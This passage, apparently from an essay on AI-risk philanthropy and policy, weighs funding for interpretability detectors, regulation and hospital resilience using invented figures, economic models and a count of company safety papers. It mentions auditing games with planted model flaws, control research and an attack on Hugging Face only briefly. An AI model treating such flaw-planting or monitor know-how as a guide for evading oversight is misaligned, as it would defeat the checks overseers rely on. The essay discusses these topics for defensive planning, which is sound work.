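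Expected loss also treats a guaranteed loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equally bad. That suits a foundation supporting hundreds of hospitals better than a single hospital that a $100 million loss would bankrupt. Courbage and colleagues report that in the standard model, a more cautious person always spends more on reducing the size of a loss but does not always spend more on reducing its probability. Someone who pays for prevention and is unlucky still suffers the full loss, with less money left to cover it. The finding about reducing the size of a loss weakens if the measure might fail, so a cautious hospital should test its backups before relying on them.

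Some risk managers use a threshold instead of an average. Value-at-Risk, a common measure in finance, is the largest loss that remains after ignoring the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. In the example, the detector and the rule lower the chance of an attack from 10% to 6%. Since that is still above 5%, Value-at-Risk stays at 100. The response programme lowers Value-at-Risk to 90. If prevention brought the chance of an attack just below 5%, Value-at-Risk would drop to zero, although an attack would be as destructive as before.

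Chong shows that someone who minimises this measure plus the cost of reducing the risk never needs to spend on both lowering the probability of harm and limiting the damage. The best plan is to do nothing, to lower the probability to the threshold, or only to limit the damage. A related measure, which averages over the worst 5% of outcomes, can justify spending on both. A government that plans only for risks above some probability should be careful, because its budget may depend on where it sets that threshold.

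### When there is no recovery, or everything fails at once

If the loss is a permanent catastrophe, the detector and the rule still reduce the expected loss from 10 units to 6, but the response programme doesn't reduce it further. Cook and Graham noticed a related gap in 1977, when Ehrlich and Becker's theory dealt with things markets value properly but no similar theory existed for things people can't replace.

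If the foundation instead spent its $3 million on DNA screening that cut the remaining probability by a tenth, the expected loss would fall from 6 to 5.4, the same result as the response programme achieves when recovery is possible.

Defence in depth also works less well than it appears if the layers share a weakness. The foundation could add a second detector for developers to use on the same models as the first. The expected loss would fall from 6 to 4 if the second detector caught half of what the first one misses, but would stay at 6 if it missed exactly the same cases. The second detector beats the response programme, which saves 0.6 units, only if it catches more than 15% of what the first one misses.

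Adding detectors cannot bring the expected loss below 2 units in this example, because a fifth of the original risk comes from models that nobody uses them on. Reducing that part requires better enforcement or measures such as backups. But if attackers skilled enough to get past the detector can also destroy the backups, the response programme reduces only the loss from uncovered models, from 2 units to 1.8.

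An auditing game can show whether two detectors share a weakness. If each finds 50 of 100 planted flaws, together they could find anywhere from 50 to 100, or about 75 if their misses are unrelated. The foundation should decide whether to fund a second detector based on how many flaws the two find together. It could also test a response programme with the attacks that got past the detectors, rather than the simpler ones most drills use.

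### Projects that are all or nothing

The rule that the last dollar should do equal good everywhere fails for projects with a minimum size. Suppose a law already requires detectors, and the laboratory needs its full $3 million to produce one. The first $2 million saves nothing, and the third million saves 4 units. Each million spent on the response programme saves about a third of a unit.

A foundation that allocated its budget $1 million at a time would always choose the response programme, because the next million for the laboratory would look useless each time. After spending $3 million, it would have saved 1 unit when it could have saved 4. It can avoid this mistake by comparing plans for the whole budget.

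The equal-return rule can fail for prevention even when programmes have no minimum size. According to *The Self-Protection Problem* (Peter, 2025), the gain from extra self-protection need not shrink steadily as spending rises, even in the simplest model with a single possible loss. A split that equalises marginal returns may then be one of several, or even a poor one. Chong finds cost structures under which two different mixtures of prevention and damage reduction are equally good, so two funders could choose different mixtures without either making a mistake.

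Minimum sizes also create a problem between funders. Three foundations with $1 million each could pay for the laboratory together, but if they decided separately, they would all give to the response programme. They could solve this with conditional pledges, in which each pays only if the total reaches $3 million.

### Paying to find out first

A small trial can be worth funding even if it reduces no risk by itself. Suppose the foundation has $3 million, the rule is in force, and the laboratory has a one-in-five chance of producing a working detector. A working detector would save 4 units, so funding the laboratory outright saves 0.8 units on average. The response programme saves 1 unit for the same money, so the laboratory seems the worse choice.

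Now suppose that a $300,000 trial could show whether the detector will work, and that its cost counts towards the laboratory's $3 million. If the trial succeeds, the foundation pays for the rest of the laboratory and saves 4 units. If it fails, the remaining $2.7 million goes to the response programme and saves 0.9. On average this plan saves

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.52 units

which is about half as much again as the foundation could save by committing all its money at once. The trial does not have to be perfect. If it gave the wrong answer one time in five, the average saving would still be about 1.25 units. Only if it were wrong more than about 39% of the time should the foundation skip it and pay for the response programme.

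Courbage and colleagues reserve the word "precaution" for decisions like this, in which people act on imperfect knowledge and expect to learn more. The trial is valuable because the funder can still change course. A foundation that had already promised the laboratory its full grant would learn the same thing but could not act on it.

A trial should test the project's most doubtful assumption, not simply carry out the project on a smaller scale. If the laboratory needs $3 million to build a detector, trying to build a smaller one with a tenth of the money will fail however good the idea is. The money should instead go to testing an assumption such as whether the method finds flaws planted in a public model when simpler methods miss them. For a response programme, the most doubtful assumption may be that staff can restore a ward's records from the backups in time, and one hospital is enough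 to start testing that.

The calculation also leaves out the damage done while the foundation waits for a trial's result, so it is a much stronger argument for a three-month trial than for a two-year one.

### What would developers fund anyway?

The laboratory's detector is worth less to a funder if AI companies were going to build it themselves. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one approach.

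| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately flawed models for research | 1 |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
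| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0 |

Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives: reputation, regulation, and whether the work makes products more useful. All three favor work on human feedback, which makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. The commercial case for interpretability is weaker because customers seldom notice it, though it helps companies recruit researchers and could eventually help them improve their models. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, so their number may reflect one company's interests more than the industry's.

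Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three approaches: deliberately flawed models, interactions between several AI systems, and safety by design, which looks for kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe. Later events only partly support this. Anthropic built a flawed model for its 2025 auditing game, but Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this exception because Anthropic's researchers pioneered that work. The attack on Hugging Face gave companies a strong reason to study groups of agents, but the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI promised afterwards are a narrower task than understanding how agents behave together.

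The count could not capture how interpretability research has changed. Google DeepMind has cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, while Anthropic has produced the Jacobian lens. Companies still fund the field, but a grant for a method that one of them has dropped could have a large counterfactual effect. The grant could also repeat a failure, so the laboratory seeking it should explain why its version would do better.

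Other funders sometimes support research that companies do little of. Safety by design had only two company papers, but the British agency ARIA had put £59 million into one branch of it. Control had no company papers, and has since attracted some of the largest philanthropic grants. Delaney and colleagues say their analysis isn't enough on its own to identify good grants. It also leaves out work on protecting the rest of society, so it can't show what companies would pay to make hospitals more resilient.

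In the example, the rule raises the detector's value from 1 unit to 4, but it also gives developers a reason to build a detector themselves. If the rule made it 80% likely that they would, the foundation's grant would be worth 0.8 units on average, less than the 1 unit it would be worth with no rule and no one else building a detector. The rule makes the grant more valuable only if the chance of developers building a detector is below 75%.

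Once developers are likely to build the detectors themselves, the foundation should pay for work they have less reason to do well. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may prefer evaluations their own models can pass, and therefore see a case for governments and philanthropists to support safety evaluations however much the companies spend. In the example, the foundation would pay someone independent to check whether the developers' detectors halve the risk.

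### A large foundation

A foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year can pay for whole laboratories, run many trials and keep money in reserve for whatever succeeds. I doubt it could find a more defensible starting point than splitting its budget equally among the three strategies. Nobody has good evidence for ranking them, and an equal split did almost as well as the best split in the earlier table of invented figures.

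The interpretability third should first fund trials and independent tests, and fund large laboratories only after a good result. The regulation third should go first to regulators that have powers but few technical staff, and the resilience third to organisations such as small hospitals.

The foundation should move money towards interpretability when a detector has beaten simpler methods in an independent trial and a rule obliges developers to act on such results. Either alone is a weak reason to move money, because in the example the detector alone saves 1 unit and the rule alone saves none. The foundation should withdraw the money once developers are likely to pay for the work themselves. If detectors fail several well-designed trials, the money should go to resilience, or to another kind of prevention if the foundation is mainly worried about permanent catastrophes.

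### A small donor

Someone with $50,000 should usually give it all to one project. The gift is too small to use up a programme's best opportunities, so the best use of the first dollar is probably still the best use of the last. Splitting the money equally between interpretability, regulation and resilience would move two-thirds of it to options the donor considers worse. The field as a whole still funds a mixture of work because other donors pay for the other areas.

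A good choice for a small donor would be a trial or independent check too small for a large funder to spend time on. For example, $50,000 could pay a researcher to repeat a company's interpretability experiment on an open model. A donor who doesn't need a tax deduction could instead fund lobbying more freely than a foundation can, but this is useful only if the donor knows of a bill worth supporting and a group that could help it pass.

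The donor should change projects when the current one reaches its target or a large funder takes it over. A laboratory that needs $3 million is a poor choice unless the donor can make a conditional pledge or the laboratory has already raised all but $50,000.

### A state that hosts frontier developers

A state such as California can inspect and compel developers in ways that others can't, so it should pay for enforcement first. When the detector exists, each extra 10 percentage points of use saves 0.5 units, so raising use from 20% to 80% saves 3 units. That is more than three times what the response programme would save at the start.

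The state should begin shifting money to resilience as compliance rises. At 80% use, the response programme saves 0.6 units. Spending another $3 million on enforcement would save more only if it raised use by more than 12 points, which inspectors may struggle to do when the remaining developers are the hardest to find. The state should shift sooner if attackers move to models its rule doesn't cover, such as copies of open-weight models.

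Two ministries can easily get this balance wrong if they plan separately. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) imagine an island that floods every other year. Dikes 6 feet high reduce the floods to one year in six, and 15-foot dikes reduce them to one in eleven. To have 100 tonnes of food stored for each flood, the island must set aside 100 tonnes every dry year if it has no dikes, 20 with the lower dikes and 10 with the higher ones.

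Prevention therefore makes preparation cheaper. But if the stored food makes up for the whole loss, the officials in charge of dikes may see no damage left to prevent, and ignore the saving in food. In Ihori and McGuire's model, a country that can prepare at a fair price but doesn't coordinate prevention and preparation never builds the dikes. They conclude that governments tend to focus too much on limiting losses and too little on preventing them.

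That conclusion is theoretical, and some forms of resilience differ from the island case. A hospital's backups, for example, cost about the same each year however rare attacks become. Still, the warning applies to a state whose health ministry pays for emergency plans while another department regulates AI. The finance ministry should count any saving in the health budget as a benefit of regulation, and compare the two programmes before setting either budget.

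### A state that does not

Most states have no frontier developers and too small a market to influence foreign ones. If such a state passed its own rule, developers might use the detector on models accounting for 22% of the risk instead of 20%, which would save 0.1 units. The response programme would save 0.9, so the state should fund resilience first. It could put a smaller amount into sharing incident reports and sending staff to another country's testing institute, where they would learn about models they can't inspect at home.

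The split should change if the state can join a group of countries that regulates together. In the example, spending $3 million on joining does more good than the response programme if it raises use of the detector by more than 18 percentage points. Such an increase might be possible in a group like the European Union, where even a member with no developers belongs to a market that companies don't want to lose.

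States with developers and states without them could also agree to specialise. One could enforce rules that make attacks less likely everywhere, while the other keeps vaccines that both can use. Ihori and McGuire find that two countries that specialise in this way can both do better than they would alone, but that a country providing both kinds of protection for everyone gains nothing from the arrangement. They also find that these arrangements tend to be unstable, so a state that depends on its neighbour's inspectors should have a written agreement and a say in what they inspect.

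A state without AI developers has the hardest choice if most of its expected loss comes from permanent catastrophes. Backups and emergency wards would then prevent little of that loss, and the state can't order a foreign company to change its models. It should spend more on the joint rules and shared testing, even if its chance of influencing them is small, and keep enough resilience money to deal with the attacks its hospitals already face.
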